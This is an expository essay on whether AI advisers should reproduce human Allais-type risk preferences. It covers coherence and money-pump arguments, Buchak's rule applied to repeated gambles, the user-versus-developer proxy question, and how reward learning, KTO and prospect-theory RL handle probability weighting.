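Some writers on AI risk expect such design decisions to matter less as systems become more capable. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, because otherwise they could accept a series of trades that was certain to lose them something valuable. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the related argument that if an agent does not defeat its own aims in certain ways, we can describe it as having consistent utilities. On this view, a very capable adviser that began by copying its user's Allais choices would eventually stop doing so.

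Bales (2023), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, argues that this reasoning fails, but he thinks the way it fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI. A summary by Riley Harris divides the reasoning into three claims, all of which Bales rejects: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility.

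There is reason to doubt the first claim even if capable systems are good at protecting themselves. A money pump against the Allais pattern needs a trader who makes offers at the right moments. A system that trades in financial markets may well meet one, and its developer would see the losses, but a system that books travel might never meet one, and removing the pattern could cost more than it saved. Katja Grace defends a more modest position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The force in her title would presumably be strongest where inconsistent choices are frequent and expensive. This makes it plausible that trading systems will lose the Allais pattern, but gives much less reason to expect the same of an adviser that helps someone choose a pension once.

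*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the second claim. Writers on AI safety often say that theorems prove an agent must maximise expected utility or else adopt a strategy that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links expected utility to the axioms and does not address losses. The Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

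Money-pump arguments might fill the gap, but Thornley points out that they depend on premises that could be false. He concentrates on completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can protect itself with the rule mentioned earlier, never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up, and following this rule never makes it act against a preference. One reader commented on *There are no coherence theorems* that the title is plainly wrong and that Thornley would need a stronger case against completeness. Some of this disagreement is about what deserves to be called a coherence theorem, but the premises of the money-pump arguments need defending either way.

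Thornley also suggests that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps have not established the other axioms either, because Gustafsson's arguments for those axioms rely on completeness. This is true of his argument for the form of independence that expected utility theory requires, but his two pumps against Allais-type choices assume neither completeness nor transitivity. An agent with a gap in its preferences can follow Thornley's policy and refuse an exchange without losing anything by its own standards, but an agent with the Allais pattern would have to refuse $24,000 that it wants.

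Even Gustafsson does not give a full money-pump argument for continuity, one of the four axioms, but only what he calls almost a money-pump argument. He mentions a rule, stochastic leximin, under which an agent in effect puts avoiding the worst outcomes first and considers better outcomes only to break ties. An agent that follows this rule satisfies the other three axioms, and no trader can force it into a certain loss. But it does not maximise expected utility, because no prize would make it accept even a slightly higher chance of the worst outcome.

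*On The Independence Axiom* goes further and recommends giving up expected utility theory as an account of humans, current AI systems and possible superintelligences. Its main example is an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth and who, it says, breaks independence without becoming exploitable. The example does not support the conclusion very well, because when returns compound, maximising the growth rate amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. The logarithm is an ordinary utility function, and an investor who used it would not choose both 1A and 2B. Resolute choice is a better example for the essay, provided we accept that a capable system would keep refusing money that it prefers.

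The last of the three claims is about what we could predict if an AI system maximised expected utility. Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we could predict very little, because a utility function over complete histories of the world can fit any behaviour. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the system behaves as it actually does, and 0 to the rest. A robot that only twitched would maximise the expected value of such a function, and so would an AI system that chose 1A on Monday and 2B on Tuesday.

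As with redescribed outcomes, we get a prediction only if we restrict what the utilities can depend on, and the threat of money pumps does not provide that restriction. A capable system that had learned to value its client's peace of mind could keep choosing 1A and 2B, and no trader could profit from it by offering only money.

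## Whether many small choices should be judged one by one or together

Most people face few gambles as large as Allais's in a lifetime. An AI system may make the same kind of small choice millions of times for different people. A rule that looks sensibly cautious for one choice can look wasteful once we add up the results.

### One flip and a hundred flips

Samuelson (1963) described offering a colleague a coin flip that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such flips. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, uses this story to test Buchak's rule.

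One flip is worth $50 on average. A hundred independent flips are worth $5,000 on average, and the colleague loses money only if 33 or fewer of them are wins, which has a probability of about 0.0004.

Buchak's rule, which weights each improvement over the worst outcome by a function r of its probability, can match the colleague's preferences. If his utility equals the number of dollars and r(p) = p², one flip is worth −$100 + 0.25 × $300 = −$25, so he refuses it.

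When r(p) = p², a quicker way to calculate this value is to take the average of the lower result from two independent plays of the gamble. This works because if one play has chance p of reaching a given level, the lower result reaches it only when both plays do, which has chance p². With one flip, the lower result is $200 only if both plays win, so the average is 0.25 × 200 − 0.75 × 100 = −$25 again.

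Two runs of a hundred flips usually end fairly close together. They differ by about $1,690 on average, so the lower one averages half that amount below $5,000, or about $4,155. (*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* prints $4,004.56, which seems to be a slip, but its argument does not depend on the difference.) For n flips, the value is

n × [50 − 150 × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ],

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n.

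| Flips | Average total | Value under Buchak's rule | Value per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25.00 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | $49.9 million | $49.92 |

This agent accepts any bundle of three or more flips. Over a million flips, its caution costs it only eight cents a flip.

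By contrast, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), whose choices do not depend on its wealth, refuses both one flip and a hundred when α = 0.01. It refuses any gamble for which the average of exp(−0.01x) is above 1, where x is the gain or loss. For one flip, the average is 0.5 × [exp(−2) + exp(1)], or about 1.43. The averages for independent flips multiply, so the average for a hundred flips is about 1.43 to the hundredth power. The agent would pay up to $35.54 to avoid one flip and up to $3,554 to avoid a hundred.

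That seems extreme for a bundle that almost never loses money. The agent's expected utility depends almost entirely on runs in which it loses about 95 of the hundred flips, and so about $8,500, because it dislikes a loss that large so much that even a tiny chance of one outweighs everything else. A less cautious CARA agent, with α below about 0.0048, accepts one flip and any number of them.

### Samuelson's argument

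Samuelson thought his colleague had committed a "fallacy of large numbers". Suppose the colleague would refuse the flip at any level of wealth he could reach during the series, from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. He would then refuse the last flip however the first 99 had turned out. If he maximises expected utility, he must therefore prefer 99 flips to 100. By the same reasoning he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

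This argument does not apply to an agent following Buchak's rule, because the agent evaluates the series as a whole. It would refuse the hundredth flip if offered it alone, but at the outset it prefers 100 flips to 99. This conflict between earlier and later preferences makes money pumps possible.

Under expected utility theory, the colleague's refusal of a single flip is the stranger of his two choices. Rabin's result implies that if he would refuse it at every level of wealth, he should also refuse a flip that would either lose him $200 or win him $20,000. An agent whose utility is the square root of its wealth, by contrast, refuses Samuelson's flip only if it has less than $112.50. An expected-utility maximiser designed to have ordinary caution about large losses will therefore accept small favourable bets, singly or together.

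### The long-run argument

The colleague's choices seem to favour Buchak's rule, since it allows both of them. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* draws the opposite conclusion. People face small gambles all the time, such as whether to cycle to work or take an unreliable train. Someone who makes one plan for all of them and keeps to it should evaluate them together, and Buchak's rule then gives nearly the same advice as expected utility theory. A person following the rule would therefore rarely show the caution it was supposed to justify.

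The alternative is to let people decide how far ahead to plan. But if taking the train is like Samuelson's flip, someone with r(p) = p² should cycle when planning two days at a time and take the train when planning three. Knowing r would then be little help in predicting how a person will behave. The same would be true of an AI system, whose caution could depend on whether its developer had it plan by the day or by the week.

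An agent that cannot commit itself to a plan may still refuse every flip. It knows it will refuse the last one, so it treats the one before as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the first. It would pay up to $4,155 to bind itself to accept the whole series. Thoma points out that this backward reasoning needs a known final flip, which an AI system in continuous use may not have.

Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* (2023) replies to this argument and to related ones by Stefánsson and Zhao. Zhao, like Thoma, defends keeping to a plan. By Wilkinson's account, Stefánsson and Samuelson both claim that an expected-utility maximiser who prefers the safer option once will prefer it however often the choice recurs. Wilkinson objects that this holds for CARA utility but not in general, and offers a proof that agents whose absolute risk aversion steadily rises or falls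 with wealth eventually choose whatever is best on average. That conclusion seems too strong, because an agent whose α fell from 0.02 towards 0.01 as it grew richer would still refuse Samuelson's flip at every level of wealth, and so would refuse any number of them.

Wilkinson's exceptions are more persuasive. If two options have the same average payoff, a risk-averse agent keeps preferring the safer one however often it chooses. It also stays cautious about large bets, even after accepting many small ones. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² has already committed to a hundred of Samuelson's flips, which it values at $4,155, and is offered another flip that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000. Accepting would cut the value of the whole collection to about $2,080, so it would decline.

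The number of repetitions needed can also be very large. In Wilkinson's example, a $50 donation either cures one person of blindness for certain or has a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured must face more than 2,540 such choices before it prefers the gamble. For Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives a figure of 11, which cannot be right. With 11 gambles, the lower of two runs is zero unless both include a success, which happens about 1% of the time, so the gambles are worth only about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 for certain. The same shortcut gives a correct figure of about 320,000.

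The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case as it applies to people, since no donor makes 320,000 such gifts. An AI system that distributed small grants for a large charity might make that many.

### Background risk and the Allais pattern

Whether a choice is judged alone or together with a person's other risks also matters in Allais's own problems, because someone who takes the sure million still faces uncertainty in the rest of their life. Thoma and Weisberg model this background risk by replacing each prize with a bell curve centred on its utility. They use the utilities of 0, 1 and 2 from the earlier illustration of Buchak's rule.

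With r(p) = p² and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lower of two draws from the same bell curve averages 0.113 below the curve's centre. This loss always applies to option 1A, so its value falls from 1 to 0.887. In option 1B, two draws land on the same prize only about 80% of the time. When they land on different prizes, the smaller prize almost always gives the lower result, so background risk makes hardly any difference. The value of 1B therefore falls only from 0.990 to 0.900, and the agent now prefers 1B to 1A. It still prefers 2B to 2A, so it no longer makes the Allais choices.

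The Allais pattern returns if the standard deviation is below about 0.09. This requires the value of the rest of the person's life to vary by less than a tenth of what the first million is worth to them, which seems unlikely. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) answered the objection in two ways, and Thoma and Weisberg's *No escape from Allais* (2019) raised technical and philosophical problems for both.

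Background risk matters for modest sums too. A client might make the common-ratio choices because she weights each probability p by the average of p and p², as in the earlier examples. If the rest of her finances vary independently by about $10,000 a year and her AI adviser applies the same rule to her total wealth, an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $164 more than a sure $3,000. The adviser would also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, so it would choose the $4,000 gamble both times. Taking her other finances into account would therefore remove the Allais pattern without any change in her attitude to risk.

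### The moral proxy problem

A choice can be judged together with choices that affect other people, as well as with the other choices in one person's life. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whether an artificial agent stands for the individual user or for someone who controls many such agents at once, such as a developer or a regulator.

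In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Compared with saving the one person, the gamble either gains two lives or loses one, so it has the same structure as Samuelson's coin flip. Many human coordinators would save the one person, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a developer who chooses the gamble for a hundred independent emergencies of this kind would save 150 people on average, instead of 100. The chance of saving fewer than 100 is about 0.04%.

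The developer's case depends on how much better the gamble is. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves only slightly more than one life on average. Over a hundred emergencies, always taking that gamble has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than saving one each time. Over 10,000 emergencies the chance is about 8%, and over a million it is practically zero. A developer with a worldwide system would therefore have a much stronger reason to take the gamble than a single ambulance service.

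Even a developer who shared users' caution might not reproduce their Allais choices. The client described earlier prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If five people like her face that choice independently and the developer applies her rule to their combined winnings, the developer takes the gamble for all five, because each gamble is then worth about $3,010. The developer also takes the larger prize for them in the second common-ratio choice, so the Allais pattern disappears with only five people.

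Thoma gives several reasons for adopting the user's perspective. Users live with the results, often see the harm at close range and may feel responsible for it. Reasonable people also disagree about risk, which is a reason to let users choose. But developers make one decision that determines many outcomes, and they would have to ignore the combined results to act purely for individual users. Whether a particular self-driving car ever meets a dangerous situation is also partly luck, so it seems unfair to blame the unlucky owner alone, and there is some reason to hold the company responsible for the whole fleet.

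An AI system that acts for its users will almost certainly produce worse total results than one that acts for its developer, but acting for the developer gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves. Sharing responsibility between users and developers does not remove the conflict, because each may have to answer for choices that only the other would have made.

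The usual way of building artificial agents, as Thoma describes it, favours the developer's perspective. Designers specify a score and have the agent maximise its average, which makes the agent neutral about risks to the score. An agent that scored one point for each life saved would always take the 34% chance of saving three. This design in effect decides whom the agent represents, though few designers present it that way.

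### When one model makes every choice

Thoma's figures are for independent outcomes. But if copies of one AI system make every choice, they may share a flaw or put everyone's money into the same market. The table shows three ways a hundred of Samuelson's flips might be linked. In each case a single flip has a 50% chance of winning and the average total is $5,000.

| How the flips are linked | Chance of an overall loss | Value under Buchak's rule, r(p) = p² |
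|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each flip | 0.04% | $4,155 |
| Separate coins, but a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes every flip lose | 10% | about $2,820 |
| One coin for all the flips | 50% | −$2,500 |

In the middle row, even a million flips leave a 10% chance of losing all of them, and the value levels off at about $35 a flip instead of approaching $50. If the chance of a shared flaw were above one in three, the agent would refuse any number of flips. The developer therefore has to estimate how likely the copies are to fail together, and a good record on separate small choices may not help much with that estimate.

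When bets are correlated, an agent with CARA can also judge them differently one by one than together. With α = 0.001, it accepts one flip and any number of independent flips, but it would pay about $9,300 to avoid a hundred flips decided by one coin. Forethought considers copies of an AI system that care about one another's money as much as their own, and copies that don't care about it at all. A copy that cared only about its own money would accept its flip, while copies that cared equally about all their winnings would refuse if they knew that one coin decided every flip.

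A user who gets one flip faces the same odds whether or not other people's flips depend on the same coin. Correlation therefore gives the developer a reason for caution that individual users don't have, so a system acting for the developer could be more cautious than its users.

Choices can also affect one another without sharing a source of error. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) points out that a developer of self-driving cars can look for the combination of driving styles that is safest when the cars interact. An individual owner has to take the other cars' behaviour as given. Even someone who rejects risk neutrality therefore has a reason to judge the choices together.

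### When the losers do not share the gains

A hundred flips for one client are very different from one flip for each of a hundred clients. The total is the same, but in the second case about fifty people lose $100 each. If the clients all follow Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², each values their own flip at −$25 and would refuse it. A developer who accepted the flips for them because the total is good would overrule every client.

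The developer could avoid this conflict by pooling the results. Each client would receive a hundredth of the total, which is worth $41.55 under the same rule and has a 0.04% chance of being a loss. Every client would accept that, so the developer could take the flips without overruling anyone's attitude to risk. Pooling works for investments if the gambles are reasonably independent and the clients agree to share.

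Nobody can pool injuries or deaths in this way. Thoma describes a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people on average. Changing lanes would kill about 200 on average, with about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. But those 200 would be people in other cars, whom the car would not have endangered by staying in its lane. Thoma sets aside who bears the risk, so the smaller total does not settle whether it is fair to shift the danger to them.

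The transfer is easier to defend if everyone is sometimes a pedestrian and sometimes a passenger, since the policy then lowers each person's overall risk, and harder to defend if the same people always face the danger while others always benefit. A developer would have to look at how the risks fall on different groups, because this can't be worked out from the total or from the user's attitude to risk.

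The developer may also gain without sharing the losses. Suppose an investment company takes 10% of its clients' winnings and bears none of their losses. If it takes one of Samuelson's flips for each of a hundred clients, it can count on earning roughly $1,000 while about fifty clients lose money. The company therefore has an interest in judging the flips by their total, but unless it also pools the losses, its clients have good reason to want an adviser that judges each flip as they would.

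## Whether training on human choices can reproduce the Allais pattern

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to make its total reward as high as possible on average, which also determines how the agent will treat Allais's problems, often without its designers intending it. If the reward depends only on the prize, an option's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for its prizes, each multiplied by the prize's probability. This is the formula for expected utility, with rewards in place of utilities. The earlier proof therefore applies, and no rewards assigned to $0, $1 million and $5 million can make both 1A and 2B the better choices. More data on human choices would not help, because it could only change those three rewards. A network that learned its task badly might still pick 1A and 2B, but further training would push it away from one of them.

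### What a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that maximising expected total reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They considered preferences between histories (sequences of an agent's observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories.

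If these preferences satisfy the four vNM axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for a new event can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has already happened. For a reward that depends only on the latest event, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It says that for any event t there is a factor γ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

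- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by A, and a γ/(1 + γ) chance of B
- a 1/(1 + γ) chance of t followed by B, and a γ/(1 + γ) chance of A

In other words, putting t first multiplies the difference in value between A and B by γ. If γ is 1 and t is a tedious meeting, the agent does not care whether the meeting comes before a good day or a bad one. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the agent maximises the expected value of a utility that has the form

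u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for t and h is the rest of the history.

Regret conflicts with the fifth axiom. Turning down a sure million makes a later failure worse but leaves a later win as good as before. This widens the gap between them, whereas a γ of at most 1 can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged. A developer could get round this with the redescription strategy, by having the agent's observations record the refusal so that failing after a refusal becomes a separate event with its own reward. A reward that depends on prizes alone can't produce the Allais choices, but one that also depends on what the agent gave up can.

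Bowling and colleagues also reply to the evidence that people violate the axioms. They argue that expressing a goal differs from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so people may have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This reply works if the Allais choices are mistakes. But Allais thought they expressed what a prudent person wants, and the theorem does not show that he was wrong.

Developers sometimes use objectives that break independence for other reasons. One such objective is to maximise a reward subject to a limit on the average of some other quantity. Suppose an adviser must keep the chance of a loss at or below 5%. It can choose a deposit that earns $3,000, or a fund with a 92% chance of gaining $4,000 and an 8% chance of losing $1,000. The limit rules out the fund. But if there is a 50% chance that the order never goes through, the fund's chance of a loss falls to 4%,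 and the adviser chooses it because it pays more on average.

An objective can also violate independence in the opposite direction from Allais's subjects. Suppose an agent scores each gamble by its average payoff in millions of dollars, minus 0.2 times its variance. The agent chooses 1B over 1A because 1B scores about 1.10 and 1A scores 1, and it chooses 2A over 2B because 2A scores about 0.09 and 2B scores 0.05. Changing the size of the variance penalty never makes it choose both 1A and 2B. A developer who wants the Allais pattern therefore has to depart from expected utility in a particular way.

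### Fitting a reward to human answers

A developer might try to learn rewards from people's choices between gambles. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, use a standard model for this purpose, in which the probability of a choice depends on the difference in expected utility. If d is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one, the probability of choosing the safer option is

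1 / (1 + exp(−kd)),

where k measures how sensitive the person is to the difference.

Kahneman and Tversky's common-consequence problems show what goes wrong. The two problems differ only in a 66% chance that both options share, which brings 2,400 in the first and nothing in the second. As in the earlier proof, the shared part drops out, and in both problems

d = 0.34u(2,400) − 0.33u(2,500) − 0.01u(0).

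The model must therefore predict the same percentage for both choices. About 82% of people chose the safer option in the first and 17% in the second, so the best single prediction is the average, 49.5%.

In the common-ratio problems, the second difference is a quarter of the first, so the model can predict different percentages, but they must both be on the same side of 50%. The table shows the best fit for each pair of problems:

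| Problem | Chose the safer option | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, first choice | 82% | 49.5% |
| Common consequence, second choice | 17% | 49.5% |
| Common ratio, first choice | 80% | 75% |
| Common ratio, second choice | 35% | 57% |

The fitted model implies that people are nearly indifferent between the options in the common-consequence pair, although most of them had clear and opposite preferences in the two problems. The same fit would describe someone who values money in proportion to its amount and chooses almost at random, since the riskier option pays 9 pounds more on average in both problems. A developer who looked only at the fitted utilities could easily mistake a strong pattern for noise.

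An agent that maximised this learned reward would always take the riskier option in both problems, because the safer option's 49.5% share is just below half. In the first problem, this would go against the choice of 82% of respondents. Kahneman and Tversky's percentages correspond to about 71 safer choices out of 144, and two more would have led the agent to take the safer option in both problems.

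### Imitating answers

A system that imitates people's answers is not restricted in this way. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. A model trained this way on Kahneman and Tversky's questions and answers could learn to give the safer answer 82% of the time to one question and 17% of the time to the other. The training objective does not require the two percentages to be related.

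The reward models used for chatbots can also copy the pattern, because they usually score answers. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores. A reward model could reproduce the human percentages by scoring "1A" 1.52 points above "1B" and "2A" 1.59 points below "2B". An agent that maximised those scores would answer 1A and 2B. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent receives its reward for the answer, before anyone draws a ticket. An investment agent that receives its reward when the profits arrive could not reproduce the pattern this way.

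In practice, developers often combine imitation and optimisation. They train the model to earn a high reward but penalise it for moving away from the original model. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the size of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model imitates Kahneman and Tversky's respondents perfectly, and the developer then trains it on the reward fitted above, which favours the riskier answer by only 0.02:

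| Size of the penalty, β | Safer answer, first problem | Safer answer, second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 82% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 38% | 3% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.1, the Allais pattern remains almost unchanged after training, even though the reward does not contain it. The options' rewards are too similar to change how the model already chooses between them. A developer who found the pattern in a finished chatbot therefore could not conclude that the reward model had learned it.

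A model trained to imitate human choices may reproduce the pooled choices of a group rather than those of any one person. Suppose half of a company's users always take both A options and the other half always take both B options. A model trained on their pooled answers would choose A half the time in each problem. If it answered the two questions independently, it would choose 1A and 2B a quarter of the time, although no user does. To prevent this, the developer would need to train the model on each user's two answers together or tell it which user it was answering for.

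A model trained to imitate human choices may also generalise wrongly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly training to predict text can affect other tasks. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A model could similarly learn the usual answers to Allais's problems without learning any attitude to risk that it could apply to decisions about a client's pension.

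A developer can supply more examples by generating them from a rule. Wang and colleagues propose to survey a person or company, fit a utility function to the answers, and fine-tune the model on choices generated from that function. They found that such training changed a model's attitude to risk more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt. But their rule uses expected utility, so if the person's answers show the Allais pattern, fitting the function will remove it before fine-tuning begins. To keep the pattern, the developer would have to generate the examples from a rule that weights probabilities nonlinearly.

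### What Kahneman-Tversky Optimization borrows

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, sounds like such a rule. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it to train language models on answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, rather than on comparisons between pairs of answers. It takes from prospect theory the ideas that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that they become less sensitive to further changes as the gain or loss grows.

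KTO leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that explains Allais's problems. Ethayarajh and colleagues omit it because people never see the full range of answers that a model might give, or how likely each is. In place of prizes, KTO uses how much more likely the trained model is to give an answer than the original model was, and it takes the average change as the reference point. It can weight undesirable answers more heavily than desirable ones, as people do with losses, but by default it weights them equally. KTO may still be a good way to train a chatbot, since it matched or beat a leading alternative on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

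Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restore probability weighting in *Humanline*. They assume that people misjudge how likely a model is to produce an answer the same way they misjudge the chance of a prize, and they adjust the training to account for this. Because the weights apply to the model's own possible answers, a model trained this way has no particular reason to apply them to the 1% chance of winning nothing in option 1B.

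### Rewards with weighted probabilities

Other researchers have applied the weights to the agent's total reward, where they can produce the Allais pattern. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, did so with the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more efficient training method. Their agent maximises

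∫ w₊(P(u₊(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w₋(P(u₋(X) > z)) dz,

where X is the total reward, u₊ and u₋ measure the sizes of gains and losses, and w₊ and w₋ weight their probabilities. If there are no losses, this is the same formula as Buchak's rule, with w₊ in place of r.

If such an agent's utility is proportional to money and it uses the invented client's weighting curve from the earlier example, it values Kahneman and Tversky's sure 2,400 at 2,400 and the alternative at about 2,221. It values the 34% chance of 2,400 at about 815 and the 33% chance of 2,500 at about 836. It therefore makes the same choices as the majority in both problems.

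Lepel and Barakat train the agent by adapting a common method in which it tries a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Their version sorts each batch of attempts by reward, and the effect of each attempt also depends on its rank. Reward differences near the top and bottom of the ranking, where the weighting curve is steep, have extra influence.

Weighting probabilities makes training harder in several ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. This lets an algorithm solve a long problem one step at a time. The equation fails when probabilities are weighted, because the weight on each result depends on the other possible results. The agent also has to keep track of the reward it has already earned. An expected-utility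 maximiser with constant absolute risk aversion does not need this record, but Lepel and Barakat show that an agent with the same kind of utility may need it when probabilities are weighted. Their method is guaranteed only to approach a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best one.

The agent may also do best by choosing at random. On the same curve, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $42.06 and a 25% chance of $140 is worth $40.70. An agent that randomly takes the second gamble one time in ten, and the first otherwise, has a 2.5% chance of $140, which the curve weights at about 0.09. The mixture is worth about $44.45, more than either gamble alone. An expected-utility maximiser never gains from randomising like this, and a client might not want an adviser that chooses at random.

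### Learning the weights from behaviour

Lepel and Barakat assume that the developer already knows the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do, but most versions assume that people minimise average cost, which would hide the Allais pattern just as the fitted reward did.

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, cite Allais as a reason to use a more flexible model. They assume that people judge uncertain costs by a coherent risk measure, which has four properties:

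- A cost that is never larger than another is never riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

Ten people used a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. From about a minute of each person's driving, the method inferred styles that ranged from very cautious to risk-neutral. It also predicted the drivers' behaviour better than a risk-neutral model did.

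That comparison does not show that the drivers violated independence. An expected-utility maximiser who hated crashes could also have kept a long way back, and a risk-neutral model would have predicted that driver badly too. The method also cannot separate dislike of risk from uncertainty about the odds, because every coherent risk measure is equivalent to taking the worst expected loss across some set of probability distributions. The drivers did not know how likely the other car was to brake, whereas people facing Allais's problems know the odds exactly.

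Asking questions gives the developer more control. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a system that chooses each question based on earlier answers, allows for inconsistent replies, and then trains an agent on the attitude to risk it infers. This comes close to what a proxy for an Allais chooser would need. But the system also allows weighting functions that fall as the probability rises. A developer should probably exclude such functions, because an agent with one could prefer a plainly worse gamble.

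### A dial for caution

A developer could let users set a model's attitude to risk instead of training the model to copy theirs. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one language model to work at many levels of caution. The model is trained to maximise the average reward of the worst α share of its possible answers, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. An α of 0.1 counts only the worst tenth of answers, and an α of 1 gives the ordinary average over all of them. During training, the algorithm samples many values of α, and a small network learns to adjust the model's parameters for each one. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, the single model performed about as well as separate models trained for particular levels of caution.

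The same measure applied to prizes would break independence but would not quite produce the Allais choices. With α at 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes averages $1 million for option 1A and $900,000 for option 1B, so an agent using this measure prefers 1A. The worst tenth of outcomes for both 2A and 2B pays nothing, so the agent has no preference between them. An agent that gave this measure 90% of the weight and the ordinary average 10% would make both Allais choices. It would score 1A at $1 million and 1B at $949,000, and it would score 2A at $11,000 and 2B at $50,000.

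However, the dial in the September 2026 method controls only the risk that comes from the model's own choice of words. For each question, the method is designed to improve the worst of the answers that the model might give. A model that always replied "take 1B" would run no risk in this sense, because its reply would never vary. The dial could therefore make a financial chatbot less likely to give an occasional terrible answer without making it more cautious about its clients' money.

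### Where the task begins

An agent that weights the probabilities of total reward may also choose differently depending on when its task starts. The agent from the earlier common-ratio examples, for instance, replaces each probability p with the average of p and p². Suppose a first draw gives it a 25% chance of choosing between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. If training treats the draw and the choice as one task, the agent learns to gamble after the draw, because it prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If each task begins after the draw, it learns to take the sure $3,000.

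Training on the whole sequence therefore produces something like McClennen's resolute agent. It has the same drawback for a client who wants the guarantee once the draw is over. The developer could instead have the agent apply the weights separately at each stage. The agent would then take the sure sum after the draw and expect to do so from the start. But if someone described the same prospects as a single draw, it would prefer the 20% chance of $4,000. Its choices would depend on how many stages the developer used to describe the gamble, and a client may never see that description.

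## How current language models choose between gambles

Developers who train a model with both imitation and rewards can't easily predict how it will treat risk, so researchers have begun to measure this, mostly with methods borrowed from experiments on people. The newest results suggest that many leading models rank gambles by average payoff. Hardly any researchers have tested the same models on Allais's problems.

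### Towards risk neutrality

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements. In its basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (otherwise nothing) and a sure number of tokens from 5 to 15. The tokens have no stated use. The model faces each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times. The sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure tokens gives its certainty equivalent.

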